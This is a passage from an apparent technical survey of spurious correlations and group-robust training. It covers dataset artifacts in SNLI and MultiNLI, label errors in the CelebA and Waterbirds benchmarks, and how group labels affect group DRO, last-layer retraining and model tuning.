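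The definition does yield a statistical test. They imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source and, whenever a certain word appears with the wrong one of two labels, discards the example with probability r. Among the examples that remain, the word goes with the favored label with probability 1/(2 − r). If the writer discards half of the unwanted examples, that is two thirds, and collecting more data in the same way will not bring it back to one half. To find such words, they compute

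$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third in SNLI.

Unlike pointwise mutual information, this score grows with the number of occurrences. If 40% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, z is an unremarkable 1.4 with 100 occurrences but 14 with 10,000. Gardner and colleagues corrected for testing 28,000 words, which puts the threshold near 5, so such a word would cross it after about 1,250 occurrences. They found many more suspicious words in SNLI than earlier work had, including "for" and "to", which have the strongest statistical tie to the neutral label.

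These mild correlations affect models too. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. For each label, the model's probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words most closely tied to it than on the 50 least tied. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so these figures may not carry over to real sentences.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the definition lumps together correlations that arise in quite different ways. He uses a toy language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza is delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb, which may be negated, and the adjective. Three numbers set the statistics of this language:

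- α is the strength of the link between dish and sentiment. If it is 0.8, then 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 90% of those about sushi are negative.
- β₊ is the share of positive sentences that have a plain verb and a positive adjective. The rest have a negated verb and a negative adjective, such as "isn't disappointing".
- β₋ is the share of negative sentences that have a plain verb and a negative adjective. The rest are like "isn't delicious".

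| Part of the sentence | Predicts the sentiment when | Changing it can change the sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("the pizza") | α ≠ 0 | no |
| Verb ("is", "isn't") | β₊ ≠ β₋ | yes |
| Adjective ("delicious") | β₊ ≠ 1 − β₋ | yes |

The link between pizza and praise is spurious in the ordinary sense, because it would disappear among reviewers with other tastes and because replacing pizza with sushi doesn't change the sentiment. The adjective's link to sentiment is different. If 90% of both positive and negative sentences use a verb without negation, negation alone doesn't predict the sentiment, but a positive adjective occurs in 90% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones. This correlation arises whenever people negate less than half the time, even if the annotators are careful.

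Gardner and colleagues' condition holds for every part of the sentence only if α is 0 and β₊ and β₋ are both one half. Even then, changing the verb or the adjective flips the sentiment. So a word can predict the label without affecting it, or the reverse. Eisenstein concludes that single words will nearly always correlate with labels, and that picking out the correlations that make a model unreliable takes domain knowledge.

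His argument also applies to MultiNLI, because his model gives no reason to distrust the verb more than the adjective. Balancing the data can make negation uninformative, but it could do the same for adjectives. He writes that singling out negation "requires additional justification". He raises the possibility that we should prefer features that each bear directly on only a few tasks, which would count against a functional word such as "not".

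Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) raise a different objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They show that balancing single words is not enough. In a training set made up of "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive), every word occurs equally often with both labels. A model can still memorize the word pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs, triples and so on would fix this, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the model has nothing left to learn.

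They also argue that we want models to have some of these correlations. A reader asked who the president is, with no date given, should name the current one, although that answer is wrong for a question about 1990. This seems right for a model that people will use, and less relevant to Gardner and colleagues' aim of testing understanding. The data do not determine which aim to adopt, and there is a similar theorem that inputs and labels alone cannot determine which feature is spurious.

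### What happens when the choice is wrong

Sagawa and colleagues tested a slightly wrong attribute on CelebA by running group DRO with 64 groups, using lipstick in place of gender and adding four attributes they considered harmless (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). This lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 7.8 points but kept 84% of its gain over ERM. If the worst group was the 180 blond men, the loss is about twice its standard error, so it is uncertain. However, this was an easy test because lipstick is a close proxy for gender.

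Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested worse choices of attribute. They were motivated by a real case in which a model for diagnosing chest X-rays did better on one sex than the other, and rebalancing the data by sex did not help. The model was later found to be using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were present in different proportions in men and women. When the test data was balanced for these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

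To imitate this, they gave each example a label and two yes-or-no attributes, the culprit and the bystander. Only the culprit was correlated with the label. It matched the label in 95% of training examples with one bystander value and 80% of those with the other. In the test set, all eight combinations of label, culprit and bystander were equally common.

| Dataset | Label | Culprit | Bystander |
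|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | even or odd | background color | digit color |
| CheXpert X-rays | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | smiling |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of gender | mention of religion |

They trained 306 models with ERM and four methods that use groups, including group DRO and resampling, which draws equally from every group. Compared with ERM, the choice of groups could raise the overall AUC by more than 0.10 or lower it by up to 0.04. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The next table shows accuracy across the two values of the bystander attribute, such as men and women in the X-rays, averaged over group DRO and resampling.

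| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse half | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Bystander | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Bystander and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Culprit and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Culprit, bystander and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the bystander was no better than grouping at random, even when the goal was equal accuracy for the bystander's two values. Grouping by culprit and label narrowed that accuracy gap far more. A gap between men and women is therefore not a sufficient reason to use them as the training groups. The standard deviations are about 2 points for the accuracies and larger for the gaps, so the small differences between ERM and the first three groupings could be noise.

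Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test data by changing only the weights of the groups. With p_j as the share of each of the eight combinations after reweighting, the distance is

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

(They print this divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, but the formula above reproduces their figures.) The original training data have a divergence of 0.527. Reweighting by sex changes nothing, because men and women are already equally common and the culprit still matches the label in 87.5% of cases. Reweighting by culprit and label reduces the divergence to 0.113. The rest remains because 80% of the exceptions share one of the bystander's two values, and reweighting all eight combinations removes it.

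The smaller this distance, the higher the AUC, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. This result is limited because nearly all the groupings have one of three distances, and calculating the distance requires knowing the test distribution. Alloula and colleagues tuned the training settings for ERM and kept them for the other methods. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs much stronger regularization than ERM to do well, so some methods may have scored below ERM because they were poorly tuned. The comparison between groupings is fairer because every grouping had the same settings.

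Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference to the results. This agrees with the 64-group run, where including four unneeded attributes did little harm. Someone unsure which of several annotated attributes causes the gap can therefore include them all, at least when each group has enough examples. Leaving out the attribute that causes the gap does more harm, and Alloula and colleagues advise against using these methods at all when the cause is unknown.

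### In defense of naming an attribute

Requiring good accuracy on every distribution within some distance of the training data would avoid the choice of attribute, but Sagawa and colleagues rejected such broad sets as too pessimistic. The Waterbirds counts show why. Going from the training mixture to four equal groups raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 25%, a factor of about 21. Suppose we name no groups and allow every distribution that raises the weight of any photograph by up to that factor. The worst such distribution puts as much weight as possible on the photographs the classifier gets wrong, so the worst-case error is 21 times the average error, up to a maximum of 100%. The background-only rule and a classifier that is wrong on 5.0% of the photographs in every group both have an average error of 5.0%, so both have a worst-case accuracy of 0%. Worst-group accuracy over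 the four named groups does distinguish them, at 0% for the background-only rule and 95% for the other classifier.

A named attribute is also easy to dispute. Sagawa and colleagues published their four negation words, so other researchers could count how many negated hypotheses the list misses. They also listed their scene categories, so anyone can see that the "land" backgrounds are forests. Eisenstein treats worst-group scores as one way to apply domain knowledge to a model, and a reader who disagrees with that knowledge can change the attribute and run the benchmark again. When a paper says only that a model should not rely on features that fail to generalize, readers have no list to check.

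## Errors and judgement in the attribute labels

Researchers need the value of the chosen attribute for every example they score. The three standard benchmarks get these values in different ways.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the value | the category of the pasted scene | a person's judgment of a face | a search for four words |
| Same values if repeated | yes | not always | yes |
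| Typical error | the scene does not look like its category | a wrong or arbitrary judgment | the list misses part of the concept |

Anyone who runs the word search gets the same MultiNLI groups. All the judgment went into the list, which omits "not".

In Waterbirds, the script that pastes a bird onto a scene also records whether the scene came from a water or a land category, but it doesn't check what the photograph shows. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* shows a waterbird on a background labelled "water" that contains both land and water. Such an image belongs to a majority group but does little to teach a classifier to associate water with waterbirds. Only CelebA's attribute labels required people to look at each image and decide.

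### Audits of CelebA

The creators of CelebA wrote that a professional labeling company had annotated the images, but did not describe the procedure or estimate its accuracy. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) checked the labels in three ways in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. Two annotators independently labeled 1,000 random images for all 40 attributes. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, such as two edits of one picture, and compared CelebA's labels for the two images in each pair. Finally, they took the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, drew at least 500 images with each recorded value for each attribute, and had two people agree on the correct value.

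| Check | Blond_Hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between two annotators, in 1,000 images | 101 | 23 |
| Duplicate pairs with conflicting values, of 5,068 | 112 | 12 |
| Conflicts as a share of those expected from random assignment | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Error rate when CelebA's value is "true" | no audit | 4.2% |
| Error rate when CelebA's value is "false" | no audit | 0.18% |

The annotations for gender, the attribute, are much more reliable than those for hair color, the label. Hair color annotations conflict in 112 of the 5,068 pairs of photographs. Most pairs show people who are not blond, and among the 859 pairs that include a photograph marked blond, the conflict rate is 13%. Wu and colleagues give no error rate for Blond_Hair because their annotators did not agree on it often enough for it to be included in the last check.

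In *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022), Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand estimate that at least one third of the images have one or more incorrect labels. Each image has 40 labels, so if each label were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 33% of the images would have at least one error. Reliability also varies widely between attributes. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about "oval face" on 466 of 1,000 images, close to the 50% expected if they had answered at random. Sagawa and colleagues used that attribute as one of the four harmless extras in their 64-group run, so part of their grouping was probably close to random.

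Errors can go unnoticed when the training and test data share them. Wu and colleagues corrected the attribute "mouth slightly open" in CelebA, where 20.9% of the "false" labels were wrong. A network trained on the original labels scored 94.2% on the original test labels but 85.2% on the corrected ones. The same kind of network, trained and tested on corrected labels, scored 95.2%. The 85.2% is the better estimate of how well the first network recognizes an open mouth, although Wu and colleagues call it counterproductive to clean only the test data.

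### Gender as judged by strangers

Calculating an error rate for "Male" requires a correct answer to compare against, and the auditors chose theirs by looking at a cropped photograph. One objection to the CelebA benchmark is that strangers sorted faces into two categories by appearance and researchers then treat the labels as facts about the people shown. Bell and colleagues argue that linking hair color to a binary gender assigned by an outside annotator reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Their "firm view" is that researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking. They object to the benchmark's acceptability, which they distinguish from its statistical validity.

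A partial reply is to state more exactly what the label records. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, interpret "Male" as a perceived category, distinct from biological sex and from the person's own identity, and write of "male-perceived" faces. This reading suits a group benchmark because a network receives only pixels and so can respond only to how people look. Worst-group accuracy is then the network's accuracy on blond people whom an annotator perceived as men.

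The reply answers the complaint that the label is wrong about people's identity, but not the one about harm. Everyone in the dataset still gets one of two values, and the attribute is still called "Male".

Researchers could instead group the faces by something visible, such as makeup. But Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about lipstick on 133 of 1,000 images and about heavy makeup on 181, compared with 23 for gender. The higher agreement makes gender convenient for a benchmark, but it does not answer the objection to gender labels, since the annotators may agree only because they share a convention.

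### Landbirds labeled as waterbirds

The known mistakes in Waterbirds are mostly in the label. They still put photographs in the wrong group.

The published list of waterbirds, which *Just Train Twice* (2021) repeats, has 17 names, including "tern". According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script looks for these names anywhere in a species name. It finds "tern" in "Western", so it labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. "Eastern" also contains "tern", and a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee as a waterbird, along with the other two.

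The benchmark has 2,663 waterbirds across training, validation and test, while *Peel, Don't Whack* counts 2,483 after matching whole words. The difference of 180 photographs is consistent with three species being wrongly labelled as waterbirds, at 60 photographs per species.

If these photographs are spread across the splits like the others, about 7% of the test photographs labeled as waterbirds show landbirds. A classifier that judged every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds on land. One that had learned the mistake from the training set, which contains the same species, could score higher. Since LaBonte and colleagues report worst-group accuracies above 92%, small differences between the best methods may partly reflect how they classify three mislabeled species.

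The error also affected the backgrounds, because the script chose them by label. About 70 of the roughly 73 training photographs of these species probably show water. Correcting the labels without redrawing the backgrounds would turn those 70 into landbirds on water, increasing that minority group from 184 to about 254.

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, published a corrected version of Waterbirds. They fixed the species labels and removed images in which the background already contained another bird. ERM's worst-group accuracy on the corrected data was 80.8%, which they compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the original. Group DRO scored 89.3%.

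Label errors probably explain only part of the 21-point rise. ERM's accuracy also depends on tuning, and later researchers obtained 69.1%, 74.9% and 86.0% with it on the original data. The three species could directly account for about seven points at most, though training on them may also have lowered accuracy. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not report the effect of each correction separately.

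*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) estimates that about 4% of the species labels in CUB, the source of the birds, are wrong. These errors probably matter less, since annotators are most likely to confuse similar species, and a gull mistaken for another gull is still labeled a waterbird.

### Flipping 5% of the gender labels

Even a low rate of labeling errors can make the recorded membership of a rare group very inaccurate. Suppose we flip the gender label on 5% of the photographs in each group of CelebA's training set and leave the hair color labels alone. Each flipped photograph moves to the other group with the same hair color.

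| Recorded group | Correctly recorded | Moved in by error | Total | Share in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond woman | 68,048 | 3,344 | 71,392 | 4.7% |
| Non-blond man | 63,530 | 3,581 | 67,111 | 5.3% |
| Blond woman | 21,736 | 69 | 21,805 | 0.3% |
| Blond man | 1,318 | 1,144 | 2,462 | 46.5% |

Nearly half of the people now marked "blond man" are women. The rarest group suffers most because the number of photographs that enter it depends on the size of the other group with the same label. There are 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, so 5% of the women is almost as many as all the men. If p is the error rate and R is the size of the other group divided by the size of this one, the share in error is

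$$\frac{pR}{pR + 1 - p}$$

CelebA's training set has 16.5 blond women for every blond man, so flipping 5.7% of the gender labels at random would make half of the images recorded as blond men wrong. The Waterbirds training set has 18.9 waterbirds on water for every one on land, so flipping 5% of the background labels would do the same to the images recorded as waterbirds on land.

CelebA's actual errors are mostly women recorded as men. At Wu and colleagues' rates, about 2,870 (4.2%) of the 68,261 people recorded as men in the training set are women, which is 2.9% of all the women. If blond women are as likely as other women to be misrecorded, about 700 of the 1,387 "blond men", or half the group, are women. This estimate is rough because the 4.2% comes from 21 errors in 500 images, and sampling error alone allows a share of the group between about 30% and 70%. Blond women may also be easier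 or harder to mistake for men than other women. But the calculation is reason enough to check those photographs before drawing conclusions from them.

The same errors in the test set would raise the score. If 5% of the gender values were flipped, the group labeled "blond men" would contain 171 of the 180 test photographs of blond men, plus 124 of blond women. If a classifier recognized blond hair in 50% of the men and 90% of the women, its measured accuracy on this group would be 67%, because the mislabeled women are easier to classify. Errors in hair color lower the score.

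### Training on noisy groups

Methods that balance the groups depend on the recorded groups. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyzed these methods when each attribute value is wrong with probability p. They studied two versions of last-layer retraining, one that discards examples until all recorded groups are the same size and one that gives more weight to examples from small groups.

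In their model, there are two labels and two attribute values, and both minority groups make up the same share π₀ of the data. The noise changes the recorded share of each minority group to

$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right)$$

After the researcher equalizes the recorded groups, the true share of each minority group is

$$\pi_{\text{DS}}^{(p)} = \frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0^{(p)}\right)}$$

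The first term counts the minority examples that are recorded correctly, and the second counts those wrongly recorded as belonging to a majority group. If each minority group is 2% of the data, balancing raises its share to 25% without noise, 11.1% with 5% noise and 6.9% with 10% noise. At 50% noise, the records carry no information and the share stays at 2%.

Stromberg and colleagues prove that discarding and reweighting give the same worst-group accuracy, which falls smoothly to ERM's as p rises to one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally common labels and groups that differ only in their means. CelebA's labels are far from equally common, but flipped attribute labels disrupt balancing there too. After the 5% flips described above, sampling equally from the four recorded groups would make blond men about 13.5% of the data instead of 25%.

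They also report that, once 5% of the attribute labels were wrong, their method, which uses no attribute labels in training, beat methods that do on several public datasets. It is less clear how often this much noise occurs in practice. Stromberg and colleagues point to human image labels with error rates of up to 40% and suggest that attribute labels are about as noisy. Wu and colleagues' audit suggests a far lower rate for CelebA's gender label, though even a low rate may be enough to matter in a group as small as blond men. Attribute noise also weakens K, which is Bell and colleagues' measure of how much harder a correlation makes a task.

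Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, account for uncertainty in the labels with PG-DRO, a version of group DRO in which each example belongs to every group with some probability. A face that could be a man's or a woman's counts partly toward both groups. The probabilities help only if they differ between images. If we knew only that 46.5% of the photographs labelled as blond men showed women, we would have to give every photograph in the group the same probability, and the women would still contribute 46.5% of the weight. The method therefore needs a model that estimates the attribute from each image, and that model's errors become the new source of noise.

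Group labels can also be missing instead of wrong. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) addresses this with Worst-off DRO, which trains against the least favorable plausible assignment of the unlabeled examples to groups. On Waterbirds, it reached about 65% accuracy on the minority groups. Group DRO reached 83% with all the group labels but about 44% with the incomplete ones, worse than the 60% for ERM, which uses no group labels.

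Errors in the class label can be even more damaging. If 5% of the landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set were mislabeled as waterbirds, 175 of them would join the recorded group of waterbirds on land, which otherwise has only 56 photographs. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tests this kind of error by flipping 10% of the training labels. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 66.9% on CelebA. Mislabeled examples tend to have high losses, so group DRO tends to give extra weight to the groups that contain them.

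The study then flipped class labels only in the minority groups. KNN-RAD, a method that corrects labels by comparing each example with similar ones, fell from 88.1% to 7.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as the share of wrong minority labels rose from 10% to 60%. On CelebA it fell from 79.4% to 63.7%. The drop on Waterbirds is not very surprising, because at 60% most of the similar examples also have the wrong label, so the comparison tends to confirm the error. The study's own method gives more weight to training examples that resemble those in a small validation set, whose labels and groups are assumed to be correct. With 60% of the minority labels wrong, it scored 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA.

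Stromberg and colleagues likewise keep a small set of clean labels for tuning. Checking such a set by hand is feasible, and the place to start is the group with the highest share of wrong labels. In the CelebA example, someone who checked only the 2,462 photographs marked "blond man", 1.5% of the training set, would find all 1,144 women misrecorded as men but miss the 69 blond men among the 21,805 people marked "blond woman".

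## Where group labels are used: training, tuning and testing

The harm done by wrong attribute labels depends on where researchers use them. In training, group annotations can set how much each example counts. In tuning, researchers can use them to choose settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training. In testing, researchers use them to calculate worst-group accuracy. The table gives the number of photographs that need an attribute label at each stage.

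| Stage | What the group labels decide | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | how much weight each example gets | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Tuning | which settings and stopping point to keep | 1,199 | 19,867 |
| Testing | the reported score | 5,794 | 19,962 |

The classifier never receives the group as an input. Many methods that researchers describe as working without group labels avoid them only in training.

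### Group DRO step by step

Group DRO looks for the parameters θ that make the worst group's loss as small as possible. Sagawa and colleagues write this as a minimum over θ and a maximum over a set of group weights q, which are never negative and add up to one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Their algorithm updates θ and q in turn:

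1. Pick a group g, with every group equally likely, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Change θ in the direction that lowers the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η_q is 0.1 and the example drawn has a loss of 2. Its group's weight rises to 0.289, and the other three fall to 0.237 each. A group with persistently high losses therefore gains weight until the model improves on it. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which was unstable in practice. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the error of their version shrinks as 1/√T after T steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks,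 whose losses are not convex.

The algorithm was tested in 2019 on two older networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table gives accuracy on the test sets.

| Dataset and training | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
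| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, one epoch | 25.0% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI, three epochs | 66.0% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

With standard training, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The failures in the rare groups appeared only on new examples. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, raising a group's weight has almost no effect, so group DRO did little better than ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI.

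Group DRO helped much more when the network could not fit all the training data. One way to prevent a perfect fit is an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised that multiple from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Another way is to stop training after one epoch (one pass through the training data). In both cases, ERM fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, while group DRO keeps the worst group's training accuracy high. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping early did.

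Accuracy still fell further from training to test in small groups than in large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the group's size n_g:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here P̂_g is the set of training examples in group g, and C is a constant that the researcher tunes. On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best. It adds 0.27 to the loss on the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to the loss on the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the rare group until its loss is about 0.23 lower than the common group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where even the smallest group has 1,387 examples. At C = 4, the larger Waterbirds groups did worse.

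Group DRO's gains are real, but it trains on the same groups that define the test score, so a cue that the groups leave out affects neither the group weights nor the score.

### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

Simpler methods use group labels only once, to rebalance the training data by reweighting, resampling or subsampling the groups. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of the 4,795 training photographs in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

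In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0%, and group DRO reached 91.4%. Each method was tuned on worst-group accuracy. Like group DRO, and for the same reason, reweighting has little effect on a network that fits every training example.

In 2022, Idrissi and colleagues proposed a baseline that reweights or subsamples classes instead of groups, so it needs no attribute labels in training. LaBonte and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for early-stopped class reweighting alongside those of two methods that use group labels.

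| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class reweighting | 74.5% | 76.8% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.1% | 89.4% | 78.8% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | 90.7% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 73.5% |

Group labels add about 14 to 17 points on the two image datasets but at most 1.5 points on CivilComments, where balancing the classes gives nearly all of the gain.

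Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced, is nearly as accurate as group DRO with far fewer annotations. It rests on the hypothesis that a network trained with ERM does learn the core features, and that only its last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. LaBonte and colleagues describe the original procedure:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the training set, without group labels.
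2. Take half of the validation set, keep every example of its smallest group, and cut the other groups down to that size at random.
3. Run these examples through the network, record the inputs to its last layer, and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
4. Repeat with ten random selections and average the results. Choose the strength of the penalty on the other half of the validation set.

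For CelebA, DFR needs attribute labels for 19,867 photographs, compared with 182,637 for group DRO and its tuning. Its balanced set has only about 91 photographs per group, so averaging over repeated selections may matter a great deal. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a single round of DFR on a balanced set of 728 CelebA photographs, without repeated selections or the original type of penalty, and got 62.8% on the worst group.

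Some of DFR's benefit comes from using held-out data. LaBonte and colleagues split the training set in two at random, trained a network with ERM on one part and retrained its last layer on the other part with the classes balanced. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced ERM on the whole set, and they used no group labels, even for tuning. They call this result unexplained, since both parts have the same group imbalance.

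### Why tuning needs the labels

Group DRO's scores in the 2019 experiments show why tuning for worst-group accuracy requires group labels. On each of the three datasets, the setting with the highest average accuracy had the lowest worst-group accuracy. Choosing among the three CelebA models by average accuracy would have selected the one with 94.7% on average and 41.1% on blond men over the one with 91.8% and 88.3%.

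Methods that avoid group labels in training face the same problem. *Just Train Twice*, a well-known example, trains one model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It tunes hyperparameters by worst-group error on "a small validation set of m points with group annotations". These hyperparameters include how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its errors, so the annotated groups influence which examples the second model emphasizes.

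Without those annotations, the benefit can disappear. Luo and colleagues repeat scores that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues obtained on CelebA by tuning without group labels. *Just Train Twice* fell from 81.1% to 40.6% on the worst group, and *Learning from Failure*, which also relies on a biased model's errors, fell from 77.2% to 24.4%. Both results are below the 44.6% that Luo and colleagues report for ERM. (Their table has identical average accuracies with and without the annotations, which is implausible if tuning selected different models, so at least one set of averages is probably a copy.)

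ERM also depends on annotated validation data. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists two sets of worst-group scores for ERM.

| ERM | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with group labels | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Tuned without group labels | 72.6% | 47.2% |

The first row comes from another study, so part of the gap may reflect other differences in training. Still, much of the improvement that researchers credit to a new method could come from tuning on the annotated validation set, unless the ERM baseline was tuned the same way.

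### Tuning without group labels

Yang and colleagues ran 20 methods under three conditions: attributes known in both training and validation data, known only in validation data, and unknown in both. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and reran the best one with three random seeds. They cite Idrissi and colleagues' finding that choosing a model by average validation accuracy can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only class labels, worked surprisingly well.

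The validation sets may explain some of that success. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same mixture as the training set, the background-only rule would have a worst-class accuracy of 95%. The actual validation set is balanced, so the rule's worst-class accuracy is 50% and it is rejected. On CelebA, 94% of the blond people in the validation set are women, so worst-class accuracy mostly measures how well a model finds blond women. Selecting models by it may help blond men only because a model that calls more people blond tends to do so for both sexes.

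When the attributes are unknown in training, Yang and colleagues let methods such as group DRO treat the classes as groups. A group DRO score in their benchmark can therefore come from training without attribute labels. This might be why group DRO did not improve on ERM in their MultiNLI results, since the three classes there are equally common.

Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the missing attribute with the predictions of a deliberately biased network. They train a network on the images without labels, by a self-supervised method, and fit only a simple linear classifier on top. They then sort the validation examples by true label y and biased prediction b, and average a candidate model's accuracy over the resulting cells:

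$$\widehat{\text{BalAcc}}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y=1}^{K} \sum_{b=1}^{K} \text{Acc}_{y,b}(f)$$

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the method is tuned on the lowest accuracy among the four cells instead of the average. The biased network used for tuning also guides training. With no group labels before the test, the method reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO in the same table.

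How well this criterion works depends on the biased network. In a search over settings on blurred and otherwise corrupted images, the criterion's correlation with the true group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.69 when the biased network had learned from labels throughout. Such a network can fit the training set completely, and the criterion then approaches ordinary accuracy. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77), so the size of the difference is uncertain.

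Even perfect group labels don't help with tuning if some groups are missing. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding objects of different shapes and colors. The training and validation data contained each shape in only some of the six colors, while the test set had every combination. With two colors per shape, a third of the test combinations had appeared in training, and accuracy averaged over the groups was 31.9% for ERM and 31.2% for group DRO. Their own method reached 59.6%. They credit its self-supervised pretraining, because guessing the color attribute worked poorly on these images.

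LaBonte and colleagues report that one of their methods, which retrains the last layer on examples where two models disagree, still performs well when only 1% of the validation annotations are used for tuning. On CelebA that would be about 100 photographs, with perhaps one blond man among them. A worst-group score from so few examples is almost meaningless for choosing settings, so the method's accuracy probably depends little on them.

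### Current scores by level of supervision

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues published a comparison that sorts methods by the group labels they use before testing. Their method, SAGE, uses no group labels. It clusters the training images by visual similarity, adapts an image generator to the clusters, and produces extra images for the rare ones. It then retrains the last layer on generated images, with all clusters equally represented. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

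| Group labels used before testing | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning: group DRO | 89.9% | 88.9% | not given |
| Last layer and tuning: DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Tuning only: best of four methods | 92.3% | 88.8% | 78.3% |
| None: best of the earlier methods | 88.7% | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| None: SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| None: ERM | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |

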